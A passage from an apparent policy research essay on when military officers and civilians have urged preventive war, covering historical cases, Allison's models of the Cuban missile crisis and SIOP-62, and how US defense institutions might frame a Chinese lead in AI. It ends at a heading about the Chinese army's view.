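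| US and Soviet Union, 1945–50 | Anderson, other Air Force generals, Navy Secretary Matthews | Truman, the authors of NSC-68 | Soviet army would survive; allies and public would object | No attack |
| US and Soviet Union, 1953–54 | Twining, the Advance Study Group; Radford liked Project Control | Eisenhower, Ridgway, State Department | War not inevitable; victory worthless | No attack |
| US and China, 1963–64 | Kennedy and Bundy leaned toward it; chiefs planned it on request | Robert Johnson; LeMay's memorandum | Retaliation; short delay; no Soviet help | No unprovoked attack |
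| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Grechko, by one account | Political leadership; Ogarkov, by the same account | American reaction; risk of world war | No attack |
| Pakistan and India, 1962 | Senior officers | Ayub | Not clear | No attack |
| Pakistan and India, 1965 | Ayub, Bhutto | Musa, by his own account | Doubts about the infiltration plan | War |
| US and Iraq, 2003 | Bush, Cheney, Rumsfeld | Shinseki warned about the occupation | Troops needed afterward | War |
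| US and Iran, 2026 | Graham, Netanyahu; Trump leaned toward it | Caine reportedly warned; Witkoff and Kushner urged delay | Munitions, casualties, a long conflict | War |

Officers at the highest level argued for preventive war more than once, so Huntington's view of professional officers as cautious is a poor guide to this question. Sagan's pattern of eager officers and reluctant civilians holds well only for the early Cold War and for Pakistan in 1962, though it may also fit the Soviet case. In later American cases, civilians were usually at least as keen on preventive war as officers were.

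### What separates the cases

An officer's branch explains part of the American record. In the early Cold War, most of the known advocates of preventive war were airmen, whose bombers would have carried out the attack. The best-known dissenters, Ridgway and Shinseki, led the Army, which has to hold a country after its government falls. Sagan's point about leaving the aftermath to others therefore applies better to an air force than to an army.

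The Navy was split on preventive war. In the late 1940s Admiral Ralph Ofstie wrote a secret memorandum arguing for a preventive war that relied heavily on nuclear weapons. But a March 1950 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1950) mocked the promise that a "super air blitz" would win within a month, and compared the urge to strike while ahead with the thinking of nations that war had since destroyed. The Navy had just lost a bitter budget fight with the Air Force over bombers, so its sudden interest in the limits of air power served its own interests.

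There are many exceptions. Caine is a former fighter pilot, and the Pakistani officers of 1962 and the German generals who pressed Bismarck were mostly from the army. An adviser's branch of service may matter less than whether that service would face a short, decisive operation or a long and costly one.

The advice fits better with how much harm officers expected a war to do. Within about two months, Caine backed a quick raid on Venezuela and worried about a long war with Iran, so neither his training nor his career can explain the difference. Pakistan's officers wanted to attack when India's army was busy elsewhere. Twining and Radford fit less well, since a war with the Soviet Union would have been enormous. But they were comparing it with a later war they thought would be far worse, while Eisenhower was comparing it with peace.

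A rival's power to retaliate explains governments' decisions better than it explains officers' advice. All three attacks in the table were on countries without nuclear weapons, and in 1964 American officials feared that the Soviet Union might respond on China's behalf. Yet American generals went on arguing for preventive war for at least five years after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. They treated the small Soviet arsenal as a reason to attack before it grew, whereas Waltz would expect it to end the argument.

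Political leaders ultimately decided whether to go to war. They did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s or India in 1962, although officers were eager to do so, and they went to war in 2003 and 2026 despite officers' doubts.

### Debates that left no record

These eight cases are a poor sample of the advice that officers give, because the table includes only cases in which somebody proposed an attack and somebody else recorded it. When officers watched a rival grow stronger and recommended nothing, there was usually no debate to record, so nobody knows how often that happened. A count of recorded debates will therefore overstate how often officers want preventive war.

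The surviving records are also uneven. Staff officers write their plans down, including plans that civilians have asked for, while a president can think aloud without leaving a record. Kennedy's remark about the anonymous airplane survives only because an official repeated it to an interviewer in 1964, and the interview stayed secret for thirty years. This imbalance makes the military look more aggressive than it was. Anderson's punishment had the opposite effect on the record, because generals learned from it to keep such views to themselves.

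No archives on Iran are available yet, so the only accounts come from anonymous officials who talked to reporters before the president decided. Boot thought their stories looked like a deliberate effort by the military to publicize its worries. If he was right, the stories are good evidence that some people in the Pentagon wanted to slow the president down, but weaker evidence of what Caine told him.

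## How war plans and procedures narrow choices in a crisis

Officers can influence a decision about war without recommending anything. When a Pentagon civilian asked the Joint Chiefs in 1963 how they would attack China's nuclear program, the size of the raid they described was a reason to hesitate, whether or not they favored an attack. Sagan writes in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that leaders may intend to act rationally, but organizations influence their beliefs, their options and how subordinates carry out their decisions.

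### Influence without advocacy

Military planners draw up the options that leaders choose from in a crisis. A president can order only what some unit is equipped and trained to do, and planners prepare for a small number of standard scenarios. In an unexpected crisis, a leader will often get a plan written for a different crisis, or no plan at all. In 1914, the Russian government wanted to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone but had no plan for doing so.

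Officers also estimate what each option would achieve, and their estimates depend on what they count as success. If they assume a raid must destroy every target, they will ask for a large force and still report some chance of failure. A president who would accept destroying most of the targets may never learn that a smaller raid could achieve that.

The time needed to load bombers or move a division, which the armed forces know, also sets the deadline for a decision. If the rival can see the preparations begin, it may respond before the leader has decided.

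Finally, units carry out orders through standard operating procedures, most of which political leaders have never read. Units can also overlook or delay orders from the top because they are busy with other tasks. In late 1941 General Douglas MacArthur ordered the heavy bombers in the Philippines to a safer airfield. His command had not finished moving them when Japan attacked, even though the command had nine hours' warning.

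### Allison's three models

The political scientist Graham Allison made these problems famous in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. He explained the crisis three times, using a different model each time:

- In the rational actor model, a government behaves like one person who compares the options and picks the one that best serves its aims.
- In the organizational process model, a government is a loose collection of organizations, and what it does is mostly the product of their routines. The best guide to what an organization will do tomorrow is what it is doing today.
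- In the governmental politics model, officials with different jobs and interests bargain with one another, and the result may be something that none of them wanted.

The organizational model is the one that applies to war plans. Armed forces combine simple procedures into rehearsed programs, such as a blockade or an air raid. Leaders can decide whether to start a program, but they can't redesign it in a few days, so it may fit an unusual situation badly.

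Allison tested this model on a difficult case. President Kennedy gave the missile crisis nearly all his time and handled details that presidents normally leave to others, so if routines constrained him, they probably constrain most leaders.

### The air strike on Cuba

On October 14, 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Ten days earlier, officials had agreed that a flight was needed, and Allison attributes much of the delay to a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force over whose pilots would fly. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, replies that the quarrel caused only five days of the delay, and that engine failure and bad weather caused the rest. He adds that officials had restricted flights over western Cuba in September because they feared losing an aircraft, a concern Kennedy shared.

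Kennedy and most of the ExCom, his group of advisers, initially liked the idea of a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. But the Air Force had no plan for one. It had a plan for a large bombardment to accompany an invasion, so its officers talked about 500 sorties when there were only about 40 known missile sites. Their targets included airfields and, for the Navy's benefit, the artillery facing the American base at Guantanamo.

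On October 21 Kennedy asked General Walter Sweeney, who commanded the Air Force's tactical aircraft, whether a smaller strike would work. Sweeney would not promise to destroy more than 90 percent of the missiles, and Kennedy kept to the blockade he had tentatively chosen. Allison thinks the Air Force misled Kennedy. It had classified the missiles as "mobile" and assumed that the Soviets might move them before the bombers arrived. The following week, civilian experts concluded that moving and reassembling the missiles would take six days.

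Later evidence supports the Air Force's conclusion better than its reasoning. By the time the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles, American photographs had located only 33 of the 42 medium-range missiles on the island, so a strike on the known ones would have left others intact. Krasner suspected something like this in 1972 because the United States had flown 85 low-level missions after Kennedy announced the blockade, which suggested that analysts doubted that the earlier high-altitude flights had found everything.

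Krasner also doubts that the estimate decided the matter. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, objected that a surprise attack would resemble Pearl Harbor, and the president could still bomb Cuba if the blockade failed.

The military urged Kennedy to use force, but its planners' demand for near certainty made force look less attractive. Ridgway's high troop estimates for Indochina had a similar effect.

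### The Navy's blockade

Kennedy wanted to give Khrushchev time to order his ships back. On October 23 the British ambassador suggested intercepting them closer to Cuba, and Kennedy agreed over the Navy's protests. Allison suspected that the Navy never moved its line, based on where and when a destroyer boarded the freighter *Marcula* on October 26, but he admitted that his account was somewhat speculative.

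The account of the blockade line was also inconsistent. Allison first put the Navy's original line at 500 miles from Cuba, but in Krasner's summary of the book, Kennedy had ordered the Navy to move in from 800 miles to 500. A destroyer at 500 miles would therefore have been disobeying Kennedy only in the first version. Researchers who later studied naval records generally concluded that the Navy had not defied him. The distance also mattered less than officials in Washington thought, because the ships carrying missiles had turned back about a day before the blockade took effect.

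Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, did disagree over who should run the blockade. On October 24 McNamara went to the Navy's command center and asked Anderson exactly how his ships would stop a Soviet vessel. In the best-known account, Anderson waved a manual of regulations at him and said it was all in there. McNamara saw the blockade as a way to send Khrushchev a message, while Anderson saw it as a naval operation that his officers knew how to conduct.

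The submarines were more dangerous than the freighters. The Navy used the crisis to test its antisubmarine methods and was forcing Soviet submarines to surface before Kennedy and his advisers knew it had made contact with any Soviet vessel. Decades later, Russian veterans disclosed that the submarines had carried nuclear torpedoes.

### Alerts and stray aircraft

On October 24 the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and long-range missiles, went to the last stage of alert before nuclear war. Washington had authorized the alert, but the command's leader, General Thomas Power, spoke to his units about it over the radio without using code, apparently on his own initiative, so the Soviets could listen. Such an alert protects bombers from a surprise attack, but it also shortens the time they need to launch one, and a frightened rival may not be able to tell whether it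 is meant for defense or attack.

Three days later, a U-2 was collecting air samples near the North Pole, on a routine flight to monitor Soviet nuclear tests, when it lost its way and flew over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

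Also on October 27, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 without permission from Moscow. The ExCom did not know that the officers had acted without permission and favored bombing an antiaircraft site in reply, but Kennedy overruled it. The sociologist Andreas Glaeser argues that Kennedy and Khrushchev both had trouble controlling their forces once units left their peacetime routines for crisis deployments, yet each believed that the other was still in control. This belief is dangerous because a leader who holds it can mistake an accident for a deliberate act.

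Krasner accepts much of this. He finds Allison more convincing on how the government carried out its decisions than on how it made them, and concludes that the risks in 1962 were even greater than Kennedy knew. Allison published a revised edition with Philip Zelikow in 1999, by which time historians had recordings of the ExCom's meetings. Bernstein writes in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition still fails to explain the crisis and leaves some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

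### Fourteen options for one attack

Kennedy had encountered a far more rigid plan the year before. The Single Integrated Operational Plan for 1962 (SIOP-62) was the first to combine all American nuclear forces in one attack. General Power directed the staff that wrote the plan, which took effect in April 1961. That September, during a crisis over West Berlin, Kennedy received a briefing whose text survives as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961).

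The plan had fourteen options, all for an all-out attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. They differed mainly in how long the forces had to get ready. Under the first, 1,004 aircraft and missiles would leave at once with 1,685 nuclear weapons. Under the last, 2,244 would leave with 3,267 weapons after at least fourteen hours of preparation. *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (Unredacted, 2011) reports that an estimate for American war plans of this period also included 104 million Chinese deaths.

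Kennedy could spare the Soviet satellite states, except for their air defenses, and could forbid direct attacks on cities. But the briefing warned that carrying out only part of the plan involved "certain grave risks", partly for practical reasons. Early strikes would clear a path through the air defenses for later ones, so canceling them could make the later ones fail. Weapons that the United States held back might not survive Soviet retaliation. Since many military targets were near cities, millions of people would die even if no one aimed at the cities.

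Tying everything together in one plan had also solved an earlier problem, in which separate American commands were planning to hit the same targets and their aircraft might have got in each other's way. The officers also wanted a simple plan because they expected to carry it out after a nuclear attack had wrecked their communications.

Civilians shared responsibility for the result. In 1960 President Eisenhower approved the mix of military and industrial targets and a minimum assurance of 75 percent that a weapon would reach each one. The planners often aimed higher. Evidence from the historian David Rosenberg, cited in Unredacted, suggests that they sought up to 97 percent assurance for the first 200 aiming points. If each weapon has an even chance of getting through, 75 percent assurance takes two weapons and 97 percent takes about five. Raising a technical standard that few civilians would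 think to question could therefore more than double the number of weapons needed.

The plan covered both retaliation and a preemptive attack. In the briefing, the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that limiting the attack to military targets would do little to reduce the damage to the United States, and that the damage depended mostly on who struck first. They were not recommending a first strike, but a president who thought a Soviet attack was hours away could easily have concluded from the briefing that he should order one.

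Kennedy's staff had already seen the problem. On September 5, his military representative, General Maxwell Taylor, received *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum that the White House aide Carl Kaysen had worked on. It described SIOP-62 as essentially a plan for responding to a Soviet attack, with the size of the response depending on the warning time, and expressed doubt that such a plan suited a crisis over Berlin.

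The search for a smaller nuclear plan than SIOP-62 led to the idea of striking first. According to Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, White House officials and Kennedy himself briefly considered a limited nuclear first strike on Soviet military targets if the Berlin crisis turned violent. More options do not necessarily make war less likely. SIOP-62 was so destructive that it was hard to imagine using it except in the worst circumstances, so a smaller plan might have been more tempting.

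Changing the plan took years. The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) reports that top commanders and White House scientists had objected to the scale of the destruction, and that the plan appalled McNamara. The first revision under him gave the president more ways to hold back parts of the attack, but it was still massively destructive. President Nixon ordered planners to prepare much more limited options in 1974, and the first plan to include them took effect in 1976, more than fourteen years after Kennedy's briefing.

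### Presidents who push back

Krasner thinks Allison makes presidents look weaker than they are. Presidents choose the heads of departments, decide whose advice to hear and can demand new options when they care enough about an issue. In 1962 Kennedy relied on his brother, even though being attorney general did not entitle him to a role in the crisis. Officials did not always speak for their departments. McNamara ran the Pentagon but initially preferred diplomacy, which fits Schub's later finding that the Defense Department was not reliably more hawkish than State. Krasner also worries that blaming the bureaucracy excuses leaders for wars they chose, such as Vietnam.

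Robert Art argued in 1973 that presidents and their advisers often agree because they see the world in similar ways, as they did when the United States intervened in Korea and the Dominican Republic. When advisers disagree, he added, the president is freer to do what he wants. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) similarly argue that the Cuban blockade was hardly a compromise that other officials forced on Kennedy, since he and his closest associates favored it. Hoyt (2000) notes that David Welch also wrote a prominent critique before the revised edition of Allison's book appeared. Schub lists Welch among those who doubt that officials' jobs explain the policies they support.

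These objections weaken Allison's model of political bargaining more than his model of routines. Bendor and Hammond also challenge the model of routines, arguing that simple rules can produce very complex behavior. Chess has only six kinds of piece, each with a few legal moves, but nobody could play all the possible games. They also point out that routines make action possible. Without them, the United States could not have photographed the missiles or organized a blockade within days. In their view, Allison makes organizations look bad by comparing them with a perfectly rational person who does not exist.

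This is a useful correction, but a president may not know the Navy's procedures the way a chess player knows how the pieces move. A president who has never studied them cannot recombine them, and has to ask the officers who wrote them what is possible.

SIOP-62 also shows the limits of Krasner's claim about presidential attention. McNamara had the authority to demand a different plan and badly wanted one, but he could not get a very different one quickly. Krasner allows for this, writing that a president short of time may have to accept options he could otherwise have changed.

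### When plans bind most

Kennedy had nearly a week between learning of the missiles in Cuba and announcing the blockade, and he used it to move away from the air strike he had first preferred. If the Soviets had attacked with fifteen minutes' warning, his options would have been largely limited to the forces already on alert and the targets planners had assigned them. Even a president who knew the plan well could not have rewritten it in that time.

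Complex operations are harder to change because their parts depend on one another. Kennedy could let the first Soviet ship through the blockade without disrupting the rest of it, whereas removing one wave of bombers from SIOP-62 might have exposed the next wave to enemy defenses. Some cyberattacks are similarly hard to change because operators may need months to gain access to the network they require.

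Plans also bind civilians who have not seen them. Germany's chancellor, for example, had not seen the plan to seize Liège in 1914. Even a briefing can leave large gaps. Admiral Anderson described the blockade's procedures to the National Security Council on October 21, but three days later McNamara still had to ask him how the Navy would deal with submarines. Researchers face similar gaps. *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics* (Clark, Dolan and Jost 2025) finds that recent studies have produced rich data on a small scale but have neglected some bureaucracies. Meeting records can show what a general told the president, but seldom which options his staff had already discarded.

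These constraints should generally matter more for a preemptive attack than for a preventive war. A leader who expects an attack tomorrow has to use existing plans, while one worried about a rival's strength in five years has time to ask for other plans and have someone else check the estimates. American officials discussed China's nuclear program for well over a year, long enough for Robert Johnson at the State Department to question what a raid would achieve. If they had learned instead that a crucial plant was three weeks from completion, the president would probably have had to choose among raids the Air Force had already planned.

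## How the US defense establishment would frame a Chinese lead in AI

In late 2026 the strongest AI models are American and the best Chinese ones are some months behind, so a Chinese lead is hypothetical. American officials debated China's nuclear program for well over a year before its first test, and they might have about as long to debate Chinese AI. How they describe the danger will affect which responses they consider, and their published documents already describe it in several ways.

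### What the department has published

The *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), the main strategy of the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War), mentions AI only in a passage on the arms industry, as an example of new technology that manufacturers should adopt. The 2022 strategy referred to technology more than 70 times, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

The 2026 National Defense Strategy describes a shift in power, calling China the most powerful state relative to the United States since the nineteenth century and saying its power is growing. It aims to deter China "through strength, not confrontation", mainly with stronger defenses along the islands off the Asian mainland. It denies any wish to strangle or humiliate China, and says the goal is to keep anyone from dominating the United States or its allies. An official who believed that AI would let China dominate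 them could easily present a Chinese lead as a threat this strategy is meant to prevent.

The department does not object to preventive attacks in general. The same strategy celebrates Operation Midnight Hammer, the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which was preventive in Levy's sense. The strategy says the raid "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program, but also that Iran's leaders may try again to get a bomb. A month later President Trump was considering another attack, much as Waltz would have expected. The strategy never explains why it treats China differently, but China's nuclear arsenal is an obvious reason.

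AI is far more prominent in the strategy that the Department of War (2026) had issued two weeks earlier as a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. He calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He thinks moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't quite do what people intend. He never names China, and he assumes that the United States is ahead. To avoid losing the race, he wants to move faster, through seven priority projects, more computing power and giving soldiers the newest commercial models within 30 days of their release.

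The Department of Defense's latest annual report on China's armed forces, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), includes much more about Chinese AI. It mostly covers 2024, when Chinese developers narrowed the gap with the leading American models. Officials treat Chinese AI as both an economic and a military challenge, because China expects AI to transform industry and warfare. They think language models could help the Chinese military write code for cyber operations, advise commanders and tailor propaganda.

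The main obstacle they describe is a shortage of advanced chips. Chinese companies were getting more out of weaker chips, stockpiling, buying through shell companies and building a domestic industry, while government institutions sought foreign expertise by legal and illegal means. Huawei, for example, used shell companies to get about two million chip components from a Taiwanese manufacturer. Its founder says a group of Chinese companies aims to bring 70 percent of the production chain China needs into the country by 2028.

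China's chip shortage lets American officials protect their lead peacefully by tightening export controls. If China stopped needing foreign chips, officials who wanted to slow its progress would have fewer options short of force.

### The committee on future AI

Congress addressed AGI directly in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) required the Defense Department to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it, and its members include the second-ranking officer of each service and several senior department civilians.

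The committee has to forecast progress toward AGI and assess whether adversaries are pursuing it. It also has to develop "options and counter-artificial intelligence strategies to defend against" an adversary's use of advanced AI. This wording covers defense against a system that China already has. It doesn't mention stopping China from building one, although a determined planner could read "options" to include that. The committee appears not to have published anything yet. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, and the department must publish the unclassified part.

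Members of Congress have been trying to influence this work. In a letter released by his office in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, suggested questions for the committee about how large the gap with China is, whether the United States could detect secret Chinese data centers, and how China might sabotage American AI projects. In June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) received a proposed amendment that would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the department.

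Banks also asked whether AI that speeds up AI research could give one side an "enduring AI lead". This is his most important question for preventive war, because the side that is behind has little reason to fight over a lead it can close within a year, but a lasting lead would be a permanent window of vulnerability. Banks did not propose attacking Chinese AI, but anyone who later wanted to would need to be able to find secret data centers.

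Congress likewise treats sabotage as something foreigners might do to American companies. Lawfare notes that another section of the same act has the National Security Agency write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage.

The department's two strategies, the AI passages of its China report, and Section 1535 do not discuss stopping Chinese AI by force. This omission is weak evidence about the department's plans, because Hegseth's AI strategy has classified annexes and the committee's report may have one too. It is better evidence about what civilian leaders want China and the American public to hear.

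### Attacking to keep a lead or to prevent one

Researchers outside the government have been more willing to discuss an attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) identify variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and apply them to three scenarios in which AGI might lead to one. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

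Simple arithmetic, which is not from their paper, suggests one possible reason. Suppose again that winning a war is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and continued peace is worth 0.6. A state with a monopoly on AGI has a 0.7 chance of winning now and a 0.4 chance once its rival catches up. A state whose rival is about to get AGI first has a 0.5 chance now and a 0.2 chance later. Both expect their chance to fall by 0.3. The table shows how likely a later war has to be before attacking now becomes the better choice.

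| Situation | If war costs 0.2 | If war costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| About to lose a monopoly | 25% | 63% |
| Rival about to gain a monopoly | 50% | 70% |
| Rival about to gain a monopoly, and peace under it is worth only 0.4 | 25% | 63% |

The state with the monopoly is more willing to attack because it would be fighting from a position of strength. But the two states are equally willing in the last row, where the other state expects to do badly even if peace lasts. Defense officials who tell a president that a Chinese lead would mean Chinese domination are assuming that the United States would do badly even in peace, whether or not they mention war. The right-hand column shows what happens if the rival can do much more damage, for instance with nuclear weapons.

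If Burdette and Demelash are right, the most dangerous moment might come before China took the lead, when the United States had AGI and China was about to get it. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* quotes Hegseth telling a Senate committee, "We absolutely have to stay ahead". He was arguing for more use of AI, not for war. But an official who believes the United States has to stay ahead could find it harder to accept the end of an American monopoly than one who thinks the country would be reasonably safe in second place.

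The newsletter Import AI concluded from the RAND research that if war becomes more likely when leaders believe in powerful AI, experts who tell them how much it could change the world may be adding to the danger. Van Evera made much the same point about officers' warnings. Keeping leaders ignorant would hardly be safer, because they could then learn of a Chinese breakthrough in the middle of a crisis.

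### Would AGI cancel out nuclear weapons?

James Fearon, whose theory of the commitment problem explains why a declining state might fight, doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power defeat another. His paper on the subject appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania.

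Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or give it a perfect defense against them. Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. So even a country with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

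If nuclear weapons limit what a stronger rival can impose, a declining state also has less to fear from peace. This is a good reason not to treat a Chinese lead as a threat to American survival. But the American nuclear arsenal might not prevent smaller losses, such as China using better AI to win a war over Taiwan.

In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND stresses that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, even if they are wrong. A government might attack because it feared that its rival was about to make its nuclear weapons useless. Mueller suggests three ways to avert such attacks:

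- make them look likely to fail, for example by hiding or hardening AGI facilities
- threaten to retaliate
- make peace more attractive, for example by sharing information or technology

Threats of retaliation are least useful against covert sabotage, because the victim may not be able to tell who did it.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the collection, disagree about whether a fast race is dangerous. Kreps worries most about a long period in which neither side knows how far along the other is, so she thinks faster and more open progress could make relations more stable. Brundage thinks racing pushes companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security, which could lead to a catastrophic accident or a war. Hegseth's strategy includes the speed Kreps recommends but not the openness toward a rival. The National Defense Strategy moves slightly toward openness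 by proposing more contact between the American and Chinese armed forces.

### Ways to live with a Chinese lead

Several researchers have suggested ways the United States could respond to a Chinese lead without attacking. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND essay, Michael Mazarr argues against a proposal that the great powers deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to start one.

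Mazarr also expects AI to overtake people gradually, and much sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single advance gives the United States or China control over the other. He wants the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI development. He also thinks the United States should watch Chinese progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and make its AI infrastructure and society harder to disrupt.

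Mazarr concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work, which is Fearon's commitment problem again. His argument also depends on AI progressing gradually. If AI research sped up in the way Senator Banks asked about, China could open a large lead before American intelligence understood it. Mazarr accepts that a single dramatic threshold could change leaders' minds, but he doesn't expect one.

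In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy whose main aim is resilience, whoever wins the race. It draws on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. This strategy fits a possible Chinese lead better than Hegseth's does, because "speed wins" gives officials little guidance on what to do if the other side is faster.

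The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, doubts that getting AGI first would automatically make a country dominant. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August, the authors argue that a government would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military strength or influence, and might not manage it. They also think China is less focused on AGI than Silicon Valley is, though AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government. They examine the choices that governments would face in four phases:

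- Both countries are pursuing AGI.
- One is about to get it.
- One has it and the other doesn't.
- Both have it.

Those phases may be hard to tell apart. Analysts in Washington could disagree about whether China was close to AGI or already had it, and an official who wanted quick action would have a reason to choose the more alarming answer.

CNAS recommends talks with China about AI, which have better prospects since Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject in Beijing in May 2026. It also recommends an exercise to explore when and how Washington might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. An exercise is not a plan to attack, and a good one might show that an attack would fail. But it could leave the department with ready-made options for a later crisis, and a hurried president is most likely to use options that have already been planned.

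It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. Unlike most sources of national power, such as population or coastline, AI is software that a rival may be able to copy. A government that expects to catch up by theft has less reason to start a war over a rival's lead. But the leader could become more anxious, since its monopoly might last only until the first successful break-in, and this may be one more reason to expect the state that is ahead to attack.

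### Money and freedom of action

No public document shows how American officers as a group think about a Chinese lead in AI. The rest of this section is inference from the three views of military organizations and from documents signed mostly by civilians.

The organizational view predicts that the department would describe a Chinese lead as a race it can win with more resources. Hegseth already requests most of these resources in his strategy, including access to more computing power, special pay for technical staff and flexible money for fast-moving projects. He also plans an "Autonomous Warfare Command", according to Defense One. The command would create senior posts, which Van Evera considers one of the main reasons officers favor growth.

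Hegseth's race also gives the department more freedom from outside limits. The Department of War's AI strategy creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and it lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles. Under the strategy, the department must also put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, so companies cannot forbid particular military uses. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over this, which went to federal court. If China were ahead, officials could argue more forcefully that the country could not accept such limits.

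The department could get all of this without a war, so its interests do not require an attack on Chinese AI. They don't clearly favor offense over defense either, because protecting data centers and countering Chinese AI weapons, as Frelinger and Mueller suggest, would also cost a lot of money. The modern equivalent of the Air Force generals who wanted preventive war in the early Cold War would be a command that could claim it can stop a Chinese AI project quickly and cheaply.

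### Caution about a nuclear rival

Officers who opposed attacking China could find plenty of support in the Department of Defense's own report. It describes China's growing nuclear arsenal and its ability to strike targets 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland. It also describes Chinese hackers who have broken into critical American infrastructure and could disrupt it in a war. General Caine reportedly worried about munitions before the war with Iran, and a war with China would use far more.

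Officers can also cite Chinese strength to request a larger budget, so a grim description of it doesn't show whether an officer favors preventive war. When Caine objected that a draft of the National Defense Strategy understated the Chinese threat, he may have wanted to deter a war, to protect funding for the Pacific, or both.

More worryingly, officials also write in the report that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. A pessimistic officer may give little weight to the difference between being able to win a war and intending to start one. Huntington's exception for preventive war could apply here, because an officer who thought a war over Taiwan was unavoidable could see a coming Chinese lead in AI as a reason to fight it sooner. Officers may therefore be more likely to argue for preventive war when advising on Taiwan than by proposing to bomb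 data centers.

### Where civilians come in

Civilians seem responsible for the current strategy's mild tone. Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026) calls it softer on China than earlier ones. According to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, debates within the administration about China reportedly delayed the strategy's release while trade talks continued. The preface to the China report, which Congress has required for 25 years, repeats the assurances about not strangling or humiliating China, but on the next page officials write that China wants to displace the United States as the world's most powerful nation. The likeliest explanation is that political appointees wrote the passage in the preface and career analysts wrote the one on the next page.

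The tone depends on trade talks, so it could change quickly if the talks failed or if China released a model clearly better than any American one. Civilians have made the most pointed suggestions about Chinese AI. CNAS proposed the exercise on intervention, and Senator Banks raised the possibility of a permanent lead. A plan to attack Chinese AI could begin with a civilian's request, as the 1963 plan to attack China's nuclear program did.

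The White House may also handle the question itself. In September 2026 it issued an executive order on "super intelligence", and the vice president expressed a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump then named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). A president who relied on such a group would hear less from the Joint Chiefs about what a war with China would involve.

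Intelligence agencies will also have a lot of influence, since they would have to estimate how far ahead China was. In their 2026 threat assessment, they called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Jost and colleagues found that in the Cold War, hostile decisions were more strongly associated with the presence of intelligence officials at a meeting than with the presence of military officers. That may not hold today, but it is a reason to pay as much attention to the intelligence agencies as to the military.

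The steering committee's membership is a weakness, because everyone Congress named to it works in the Defense Department. They are well placed to judge what a Chinese system could do on a battlefield, but less so to judge what Chinese leaders would do with a lead. Schub found State Department officials more willing to admit uncertainty about political questions of that kind. When the committee reports in January, its estimate of how long a Chinese lead would last may matter more than its estimate of how likely one is.

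## How the People's Liberation Army would frame a US lead in AI

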